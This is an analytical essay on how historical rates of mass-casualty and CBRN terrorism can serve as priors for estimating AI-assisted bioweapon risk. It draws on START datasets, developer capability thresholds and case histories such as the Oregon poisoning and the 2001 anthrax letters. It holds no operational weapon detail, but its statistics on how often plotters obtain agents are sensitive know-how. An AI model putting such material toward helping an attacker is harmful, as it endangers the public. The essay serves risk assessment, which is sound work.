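# Historical base rates of mass-casualty terrorism as priors for AI misuse estimates

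## Base rates, reference classes and what AI risk estimates need

A mass-casualty attack kills or injures many people at once. Terrorists have seldom carried one out on a large scale, and almost never with biological or chemical weapons, which specialists group with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes a split among experts over whether AI will change that. Some think future AI systems will let more terrorists build biological weapons, while others find this speculative. Knowing the probability that someone uses AI to cause mass deaths in a given year would help in judging how serious the danger is, but there are no past cases from which to calculate it. People who estimate the risk disagree about how much they can learn from the history of terrorism without AI.

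### Counting comparable cases

A base rate is how often a kind of event has occurred in a stated record, per year, per attempt or per person. To calculate one, an estimator first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases she considers comparable to the event she is estimating. She often uses the base rate in that class as her prior, the probability she assigns to the event before considering new evidence.

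A couple planning an outdoor wedding for 14 June could estimate the chance of rain in several ways. If it rained in their town on 150 of the past 365 days, they could put the chance at 41%. If they count only June days over the past ten years and find rain on 90 of 300, the estimate is 30%. If they count only 14 June over the past twenty years and find rain in 4 of them, it is 20%. All three counts are correct, but the highest estimate is about double the lowest.

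June days are probably a better class than all days, because rain depends on the season. The single date looks closer still to the case in hand, but it leaves only twenty cases, and two more wet ones would have moved the answer from 20% to 30%. A narrower class usually resembles the event more and says less reliably how often it happens. (There is a further worry: if the local climate has turned wetter, even a long run of past Junes describes conditions that no longer hold.)

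The choice of prior still affects the estimate after new evidence arrives. Suppose that dark clouds gather in the morning on 60% of rainy June days and 20% of dry ones, and that the couple wake to dark clouds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, divides the chance of clouds and rain together by the total chance of clouds. A prior of 30% becomes 0.30 × 0.60 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 56%. With the same clouds, a prior of 41% becomes 68%, and a prior of 20% becomes 43%. The couple's choice of prior therefore determines whether they conclude that rain is more likely than not.

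Terrorism has more possible reference classes. One estimator might take all terrorist attacks and ask what share killed many people. Another might take only plots that involved biological agents, of which there are few, and a third might take everybody with a biology degree and ask how many attempted an attack in a year. These counts come in different units, and a rate from one class does not apply to another without adjustment. Righetti faces this problem when he counts the people in the world who could afford the equipment for an attack. He notes that if he had first narrowed the population to younger and wealthier people, the share likely to attempt bioterrorism might have been different.

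### Why AI developers want a probability

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is comparable. The reasoning behind such frameworks concerns expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which a developer can weigh against the cost of a safeguard. But the rules are based on capabilities, so a model that crosses a stated threshold gets stronger protection regardless of the probability of an attack.

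OpenAI has two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can do the whole engineering job without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, contains the scores on which OpenAI based its decision. For the High threshold, OpenAI ran four question sets on laboratory problem-solving and set a mark for each using the performance of human experts.

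| Question set | Source of the expert mark | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures, 156 questions | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

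The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, so a model can score low by refusing questions it could answer. Astra passed three of the four marks, but it passed the one for hands-on knowledge only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. It also thinks two of the sets may now be too easy to show differences between recent models. Astra stayed below the marks for Critical on four other tests, which covered biological design.

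Anthropic's thresholds divide the danger at about the same point. According to the third-party summary *CB Threat Models*, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. "CB-2" concerns novel weapons. In a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR describes the CB-2 test as whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised expertise.

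Anthropic has reworded that second threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new wording appears to require a more capable model to cross the threshold.

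In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse because it judged that model to have CB-1 capabilities too. Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

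These thresholds come from the 2026 documents and may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI has also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, since the Astra card. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the release to 17 November.

None of these judgments includes a probability. Astra scored 56% on the question set where the virologists averaged 22%, which is good evidence that it answers such questions better than most specialists. The scores are only indirect evidence of what a novice with a chatbot could do in a laboratory, and they are no evidence of how many people want to kill on a large scale. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw a widening gap between what developers can demonstrate about a model's performance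 and what the model can do in practice. They attributed part of the difficulty to biology, where data are uncertain and much skill is tacit, learned by doing the work and seldom written down.

In its code of practice for the most advanced AI models, the European Union asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that AI risk modelling has to go beyond isolated measures of capability and trace how a harm would come about. Righetti raises the resulting practical question of how much more likely a major epidemic would be if a trial found that an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to complete a dangerous piece of laboratory work.

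### The estimate as a product

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which had not operated long enough for them to estimate the frequency of the accident they feared most from past cases. Jackson and colleagues trace the usual solution to the Reactor Safety Study, which the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined these to estimate the probability of the whole failure. Computer security analysts do something close to this when they split a risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs.

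For a deliberate attack with mass casualties, the breakdown can look like this:

**expected large attacks per year = people who try × chance that they have the skill × chance that nobody stops them × chance that the effect is large**

The number of people who try is a population multiplied by an intent rate, the share of that population who would seriously try to cause mass deaths by the means in question in a given year. "Skill" is shorthand for clearing the capability barrier, which means having the knowledge, ability, money and material needed to succeed. The chance that nobody stops them is one minus the interdiction rate, the share of plots that police, intelligence services or others stop in time. The last factor accounts for attacks that go ahead but harm few people.

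With round numbers chosen only for the arithmetic, suppose that ten people a year try, that one in a hundred of them has the skill, that the authorities stop half, and that one attack in five has a large effect. The product is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one large attack per century on average. While the result is this small it nearly equals the probability of at least one such attack in a year. (At 0.1 the two begin to separate: if attacks happen independently of one another, the yearly probability is 9.5%.)

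Each chance has to apply to the people who got through the earlier steps, which is easy to get wrong. The relevant skill is that of people who try to commit mass murder, who may be more or less able than the average science graduate. The factors may also be correlated, since a skilled attacker might be better at avoiding detection. Jackson and colleagues criticise many simple models for treating such quantities as independent or nearly so. Analysts who write the risk as a product can still disagree. Righetti mentions that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. Righetti's own model of biological attacks by lone individuals multiplies six factors. Five of them cover roughly the same ground as the four above, because he counts the population and the share of it that would try separately. The sixth is the number of deaths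 if an epidemic takes off.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when AI is added to the tools they already had. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues asked in a 2026 paper whether language models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). Developers use the word in the same sense. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic considered uplift limited for attackers who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

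Uplift changes one or more of the factors in the product, most obviously skill. Help with planning might also raise the chance that nobody stops an attack, and Righetti allows that AI could raise the number of people who try by bringing the idea to more people's attention. Because the factors multiply, doubling three of them raises the risk eightfold. But some factors have more room to grow than others. If the authorities already fail to stop half of all plots, AI can at most double that factor, whereas a one-in-a-hundred chance of having the skill could in principle rise a hundredfold.

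For the same reason, a trial result in percentage points means little without the group's starting success rate. A ten-point increase multiplies the chance of success by 11 for a group that starts at 1%, roughly Righetti's estimate for science and engineering graduates, but by only 1.5 for a group that starts at 20%.

The effect of AI uplift also depends on how many people try to carry out attacks, which is hard to infer from past attacks. Suppose that in one world 100 people try each year and one in a thousand has the necessary skill, while in another a single person tries each year and has a one in ten chance of having it. Both worlds produce about one capable attacker a decade, so it would be hard to tell them apart by counting attacks. If AI raised the chance of having the skill to one in two, the first world would have fifty capable attackers a year and the second would have one every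 two years.

People who estimate AI misuse risk disagree about how to use the historical record of mass-casualty attacks. Some start from the past rate and would depart from it only on strong evidence. Others think the record no longer applies once AI lowers the skill an attack requires. A third group uses the record for some factors, such as how many people attempt attacks, and other evidence for the rest.

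## What the record of mass-casualty terrorism contains

All three groups work from the same counts. Most of these come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, which maintains a large database of terrorist attacks and a much smaller one on CBRN weapons. The other standard source is W. Seth Carus's catalogue of cases in which terrorists or criminals turned to biological agents. The compilers used different inclusion rules, which affect any base rate calculated from their work.

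### Three datasets and their gaps

The largest dataset is the Global Terrorism Database. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) reports more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths*, which republishes the figures up to 2021, notes that START excludes terrorism by states, lawful warfare, and violence without a political motive, such as most American school shootings and crime for profit. The database therefore omits a man who kills fifty strangers over a personal grievance, although someone estimating AI misuse would worry about him as much as about a terrorist.

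Records from the early decades are less reliable than recent ones. The private security agency Pinkerton collected the records from 1970 to 1997 and other organisations then took over, according to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*. Pinkerton's cards for 1993 went missing before the collection reached START, whose researchers could recover only country totals for that year. Collectors working on the years after 1997 used a slightly different definition of terrorism, and START says they undoubtedly missed some attacks because older news reports were no longer available. START has since applied one set of criteria to the whole period. It codes each attack on several criteria and lets users filter by them instead of imposing a single definition, so two careful researchers can get different totals.

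START's second database covers CBRN events involving violent non-state actors, meaning individuals and groups that act independently of any government. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events in it from 1990 to 2024. An earlier version, described in START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, included failed attempts, plots and even "proto-plots" as well as attacks. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 ended before an attempt because the plotters gave up or were stopped.

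START's researchers used only public sources for this database, and they included an event only if there was some sign of an ideological motive. Binder mentions that four of the five attacks on the US president with toxins (poisons that living things produce) since 2012 were purely criminal, so the second rule excludes them. To see what they were missing, START's researchers built a trial database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Its 71 events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. These totals are too low. For example, a criminal group attacked nightclubs in Hawaii five times between 2015 and 2017, and a lengthy trial never established how many people it had injured.

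Another START database, on individuals who used or sought CBRN weapons, shows why the distinction matters for AI misuse. It includes twelve people who, acting alone, each carried out a plot that killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, so a reference class drawn only from terrorism would exclude them.

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (2001) searched public sources for every twentieth-century case in which a terrorist or criminal used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent, and he accepted that he had not found them all. He wrote it because bioterrorism had become a political worry. He thought many policymakers and analysts held "apocalyptic visions of the threat", while others pointed to the empirical record. The argument over how much that record can show is more than two decades older than the present one about AI.

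### How few attacks kill many people

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, as Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths* reported when START opened the Global Terrorism Database to the public. In the regional figures that Righetti takes from the database, about 25% of some 21,500 attacks in Europe and 11% of roughly 3,000 in the United States caused any deaths. Some attackers were after property or publicity, so the share of attacks without deaths is not a direct measure of how often attacks fail.

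Deaths are concentrated in a small number of attacks. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) found that attacks killing 21 or more people made up 3.5% of the total but caused half of all deaths. Live Science reported that only 1% of attacks killed 25 or more. The higher threshold probably explains part of that gap, and the two sources also used different editions of the database (the one Live Science described ran to 2004). On either figure, the typical attack is a poor guide to the attacks that cause most of the deaths.

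Far fewer attacks kill more than 100 people. START counted 176 such occasions between 1970 and 2014, or about four a year, according to infoDOCKET's *Mass-Fatality, Coordinated Attacks Worldwide, and Terrorism in France* (2015). START's database held well over 100,000 attacks by then, so fewer than one in 500 killed that many people.

Attacks with more than 1,000 deaths are so rare that people usually discuss them by name. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. In June 2014 Islamic State murdered captured recruits from a military base near Tikrit in Iraq, and the Iraqi authorities put the dead at about 1,700. The attack that Hamas led on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200. The 2001 attackers used hijacked aircraft, and the attackers in the other two cases used conventional weapons. The number of attacks above this threshold depends on how one defines an attack,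 since 11 September could be one event or four.

Yearly totals are a weak guide to the next large attack because such attacks are rare. In 2019, terrorists carried out nearly 8,500 attacks, which killed more than 20,300 people, including 5,460 attackers, according to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020). That is about 2.4 deaths per attack, or 1.7 excluding attackers.

### Conventional, chemical and biological attacks compared

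Non-state CBRN attacks and attempts have killed an average of 1.9 people each through the effects of the agents, close to the 2019 figure for terrorism of all kinds, despite the weapons' reputation for killing on a different scale. Binder counts 546 such deaths in 284 cases. The agents definitely killed someone in 65 of those cases, or 23% (Binder's report prints 31.3%, apparently an arithmetic error). About the same share of all attacks in Europe were deadly.

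Known deaths from all CBRN attacks in the database total fewer than 1,000 over 35 years, so no single attack can have passed that threshold on known deaths. Ordinary terrorism killed about 37 times as many people as that total in 2019 alone. Some deaths are missing from the total because Binder could not establish how many people the agent killed in 28 of the attacks.

The record contains clear chemical examples of mass-casualty attacks if the threshold counts injuries, but none if it requires 1,000 deaths. Binder counts at least 5,845 people injured, or about 21 per attack, and could not determine the number injured in 38 cases. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* attributes 5,500 non-fatal injuries to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's release of nerve agent in 1995, which dominates any such total. That would be 94% of Binder's total, so the two sources probably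 differ on who counts as injured.

Chemical agents were involved in 77% of all events in the record and 83.5% of attacks and attempts. Many of these attacks look more like irregular warfare than terrorism against civilians. At least 122 of the 284 took place in or near an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka. Binder thinks researchers have caused confusion for decades by treating insurgents' use of chemicals as terrorism, because insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups. He found very little sign that insurgents had worked on biological weapons.

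About 132 events, or 22%, involved biological agents, but only 28 of these were attacks or attempts. In about half of the 132, the plotters used or planned to use a toxin. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so they cannot start an epidemic. Binder finds no biological attack or attempt since 2011 that involved anything other than a toxin. The database therefore contains almost no cases of the scenario that most worries AI developers, an attack with an engineered virus that spreads by itself.

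*Biological warfare and bioterrorism* reports that few terrorists have considered using biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop the ability, and fewer still have tried to use them. It identifies only six past incidents commonly cited as bioterrorism.

### Acquiring a weapon and killing with it

Righetti uses the CBRN database to help estimate how often an attacker overcomes the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. By his reading, it records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. The success rate is lower for individuals and for biological agents.

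| Group of attempts | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

He takes a rate of about 20% from this source and warns that it could be wrong in either direction. Successes are easier to observe than failed attempts, which would make the rate too high. But many of these plotters wanted closely monitored substances, and general biological equipment may be easier to get, so the rate could also be too low.

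Righetti's 263 "successes" are probably cases in which somebody used an agent or tried to, rather than all cases in which somebody obtained a weapon. Binder counts 593 events in the same database, including 284 attacks or attempts, and about 132 events involving biological agents, including 28 attacks or attempts. These counts are slightly higher than Righetti's, as one would expect from a slightly later edition, and Binder also uses "success" for the share of events that reached an attack. If this reading is right, 45% is the share of recorded plots that got as far as an attempt. The share of plotters who obtained a weapon or agent was presumably higher, since some of those who were stopped already had one.

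On either reading, an event can count as a success without hurting anyone. In Binder's breakdown by ideology, all 22 events involving anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with 70 of 199 (35%) for Islamists. An attack meant to make a building unusable can enter the database on the same terms as one meant to kill a crowd, and it is much easier to carry out. So it would be odd to conclude from these rates that anti-abortion extremists were nearly three times as good at killing people with CBRN weapons.

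Carus's catalogue yields a higher rate from a much smaller sample. Righetti draws 14 twentieth-century cases from it in which terrorists were interested in biological weapons. They acquired an agent in eight of these cases, or 57%, which he regards as an overestimate for his purposes. With only 14 cases, a different outcome in two of them would have changed the rate to 43% or 71%.

These rates supply only some of the probabilities that an estimator must multiply. Only 65 of Binder's 593 events (11%) ended in a known death from the agent, so using 45% as the chance that an attempt becomes a mass-casualty attack would be a serious mistake.

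Plotters also change weapons. Of 32 CBRN plots that plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a conventional plot. In 2017, a cell in Sydney directed by Islamic State gave up a planned chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan before the authorities intervened. Binder suspects that some successful conventional attackers also looked into CBRN weapons first, although nobody has shown this. The general database would list such people as ordinary bombers or gunmen.

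### Three cases

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh infected residents of an Oregon town with a common food-poisoning bacterium, in the hope of keeping voters at home during a county election. The group had built a commune of several thousand people nearby, with plenty of money and its own medical laboratory. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among food workers, and the authorities learned of the attack about a year later, when the group's leaders fell out.

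The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them on his own. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial, and a US National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of professional training and access to a government laboratory. This fits Binder's finding that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon among non-state actors and confined to crimes involving insiders.

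Neither specialist dataset contains both the Oregon poisoning and the anthrax letters. Carus's catalogue stops at the end of 2000, before the anthrax letters, and START's CBRN database begins in 1990, after the Oregon poisoning. With only about six well-known cases of bioterrorism, the choice of a start or end date can remove a sixth of them.

Islamic State had far greater resources than either. At its height it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria and had captured university laboratories and industrial sites. Its chemical attacks from 2014 to 2017 make up the last large surge in Binder's data. (Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, was behind an earlier surge in 2007.) These attacks injured many more people than they killed. Iraqi officials reported that one of the best known, on the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016, injured about 600 people and killed a three-year-old girl. The group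 did most of its killing by other means. It claimed responsibility for the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which attackers with guns and explosives killed more than 120 people and wounded more than 350 in one evening.

### Events per decade

Such surges make it hard to state a single rate for CBRN events. Binder describes a rapid rise in the early 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo was active, and a general but interrupted decline since about 2000. The total jumped in 1998 because the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group. It reported only two other events in the whole 35 years. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type, and all the attacks since 2021 have taken place in Ukraine and Russia.

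Comparing two editions of START's database gives a rough size for the decline. The earlier edition had 517 events for 1990 to 2016, or about 19 a year. The current one, which runs to the end of 2024 according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, has 76 more. Researchers added some older cases as well as new ones, so unless they also removed events, the rate since 2016 has been at most 9.5 a year. An estimate that uses the recent period as its reference class would therefore start from about half the rate of one that uses the earlier period.

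Binder breaks the totals down by weapon type only for the period as a whole. The table below spreads those totals evenly over three and a half decades, so its long-run averages are too low for the 1990s and too high for the years since 2017. In the column that includes plots, the CBRN rows add up to more than their total because some plotters considered more than one type of weapon. In the attacks column they add up to nine fewer than the total, and Binder does not explain why. The first two rows come from the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks but not plots.

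| Type of event | Years | Events per decade, plots included | Attacks and attempts per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks, nearly all conventional | 1970–2021 | not covered | over 38,000 |
| Attacks of any type that killed more than 100 people | 1970–2014 | not covered | 39 (176 in all) |
| Chemical | 1990–2024 | 130 (456 in all) | 68 (237 in all) |
| Biological, including toxins | 1990–2024 | 38 (132 in all) | 8 (28 in all) |
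| Radiological | 1990–2024 | 16 (57 in all) | 3 (10 in all) |
| Nuclear | 1990–2024 | 5 (18 in all) | none listed |
| All CBRN | 1990–2024 | 169 (593 in all) | 81 (284 in all) |

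## The case for letting the record set the estimate

Some writers think counts like these should more or less settle the estimate. They argue that biological and chemical attacks that kill many people are very rare, and stayed rare while biological training spread and scientific information moved online. They add that people who predicted such attacks were wrong. They conclude that anyone who says AI will break the pattern has to show it, and that until someone does, the estimate should stay close to the past rate.

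Few people defend every step of this argument in one place. Some of the writers it draws on were discussing nuclear weapons or human extinction, and several wrote long before chatbots were a concern.

### Rare, and still rare

In 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against a biological disaster with a million casualties. He reasoned that if an extreme and specific kind of event "has never before happened, the odds are stacked against it". He counted only two successful acts of bioterrorism, the Oregon poisoning and the anthrax letters. He also thought that few people are eager for senseless destruction, because otherwise every city would have daily bombings and mass shootings.

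Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, came to a similar view in a 2005 study for the US Army War College. He compared bioterrorism with the deaths caused by natural diseases and traced terrorists' efforts to get biological weapons throughout the twentieth century. Tara O'Toole, who headed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, had called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Leitenberg's verdict on that claim was "No. Absolutely not" (quoted in Bain and Cirincione 2006).

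The political scientist John Mueller argued from obstacles instead of past cases, listing about twenty things that a terrorist group would have to get right to build and explode a nuclear device. With an even chance at each, a group would succeed about once in a million tries, and with one chance in three, less than once in three billion. Matthew Bunn, with whom Righetti contrasts Mueller, used numbers more favorable to the terrorists, and his model put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29% over ten years. Mueller's result depends heavily on treating the obstacles as independent. A group that has overcome ten of them is probably more capable than average, so its chance at the eleventh should be higher.

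Biological attacks have stayed rare even though many more people now have the relevant training. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), yet the anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If a lack of knowledge were the main thing holding attackers back, we would expect 25 years of extra biologists to have led to at least a few more attacks.

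This is probably the sceptics' best evidence, but it concerns people who spent years in training and had careers to lose. It says less about someone who already wants to kill and has no training, because more PhDs did not give that person a biologist's skills. Batalis also points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the barrier or something else is. (Binder's 28 attacks and attempts since 1990 include toxins, which may explain why his count is higher.)

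### Did the earlier warnings fail?

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported the estimates of 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. Richard Lugar, a US senator, had co-written the law that paid for securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and he wanted governments to do more. He asked how likely four kinds of attack were within five and ten years, so the forecast periods ended around 2010 and 2015.

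| Attack | Limits in the question | Five years: median (average) | Ten years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | An explosion anywhere, by anyone | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological | "Major", by terrorists, with "numerous fatalities" | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | "Major", by terrorists, with "numerous fatalities" | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological | By terrorists, affecting "a major portion of a city" | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

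*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. It also says that nearly twenty years passed without CBRN events, which is true only of attacks on the scale in the survey. Islamic State attacked Taza during those years, for example, but killed only one person. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's 2007 campaign is harder to classify, because bombings that also released a toxic chemical killed dozens of people, most of them probably through the blast. Lugar did not define "major" or "numerous", so a reader who counted those deaths could say that the survey's chemical attack had happened.

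The survey's best-known number is 50%. Lugar wrote that the combined risk of some such attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either figure from the averages or medians. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most documents that cite it leave the warning out. Righetti, for example, reports the 50% as the experts' own estimate. Many respondents seem to have answered exactly 50% to individual questions, perhaps because they did not know, and those answers would have raised the averages.

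A 10% forecast can be good even if the event never happens. Booker and colleagues calculate that a 15% risk per five years leaves a 52% chance of four quiet periods in a row. When they adjusted the answers on nuclear attack for the quiet years, purely as an illustration, the five-year average fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%. The combined figure fits the record much less well, since a constant 50% risk would give four quiet periods only 6% of the time.

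Lugar also asked the experts in the survey how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which provides a better test of their judgement. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006, was the only new nuclear state by early 2025, when the twenty years ran out. Only three of the 63 people who gave a twenty-year figure had expected fewer than two. Proliferation among states differs from terrorism, but the same people overestimated it by a wide margin.

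Three years later, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up, made a bolder prediction. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several speakers at a counterterrorism conference doubted the risk was so high. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the prediction drew more attention and criticism than the commission's fifteen recommendations. The summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) overstated the prediction, saying the commission had called an attack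 "highly likely".

By the end of 2013 no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon, so the forecast was wrong if it meant an attack on that scale. But the commission had not set a minimum number of casualties, so even the letters containing a toxin that people mailed to President Obama in 2013, which killed nobody, could count. US criminal law also applies the term "weapon of mass destruction" to ordinary bombs, and federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber that year with using one. Under that definition the forecast was almost certain to come true.

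Its defenders can also point to the word "unless". A warning may prompt the defences that prevent the predicted attack, so a quiet period may be partly due to the warning. The commission's later judgement weakens this reply. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in a report card that gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the government had not acted decisively by then, the commission can't easily credit its warning with the quiet that followed. Other defences, such as the military and intelligence campaign against al-Qaeda, may still have mattered.

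In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees bet a thousand dollars that by 2020 an instance of "bioerror or bioterror", meaning an accident or an attack, would have killed a million people. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes this prediction from his book. Pinker took up the bet, and the terms they agreed in 2017, which The Spectator Australia reproduces, required a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. This was a lower bar than a million deaths, because the detailed terms favoured counting people who needed hospital treatment.

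Covid-19 caused enough casualties for Rees to win the bet if the virus came from a laboratory. Rees and Pinker agreed on that, but they had written no rule for a disputed cause. They later adopted one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which required two of eleven health agencies to back a laboratory origin by the end of 2024 for Rees to win. Pinker, in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, conceded that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 scientists who had advised the World Health Organization wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though their group had not been able to rule out a laboratory leak.

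The dispute over the virus's origin hardly matters for terrorism. Almost nobody claims that someone released the virus to kill people, so Pinker would have won without dispute if the bet had covered only bioterror. A win for Rees would have been evidence about laboratory accidents rather than terrorism.

A list of failed warnings is also selective, because it leaves out reassurances that proved wrong. In July 2001 Larry Johnson, a former US counterterrorism official, argued from the record in the New York Times that terrorism was becoming less deadly and that early signs pointed to a further decline in the new decade. The attacks of 11 September came two months later.

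### Who has to prove what

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) place the burden of proof on claims that AI raises biological risk. They ask for a sound account of how a model would raise the risk and a robust way to test it, and find that existing research falls short on both. In their view, popular concerns "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. One had no comparison group. Two, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. The fourth, from Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without giving enough detail to judge it.

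They add that getting the information is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill that, by some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have. So the likelihood of an attack might stay low even if chatbots made the information much easier to get.

The studies Peppin and colleagues reviewed tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. Their samples were also so small that a real but modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Peppin and colleagues don't claim that future models will be safe, and they don't rest their case on the rate of past attacks. Their criticism shows that evidence for a break from the historical record was missing, and forecasters still have to decide what to believe without it.

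The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays on claims that biology threatens human survival. He wrote that experts widely believe "existential biorisk in this century is quite low", though one critic objected that he relied on a handful of sources, some of them connected. In a 2023 instalment he answers the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century at one in thirty. They agree on much of the history. Ord notes that bubonic plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions without ending civilisation there, and that the fossil record suggests a very low natural extinction risk. But Ord thinks engineered pandemics could be worse than anything in that history, and Thorstad wants stronger evidence before accepting such a high figure. His doubts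 concern extinction, so they give little reason to doubt the risk of an attack that kills ten thousand people.

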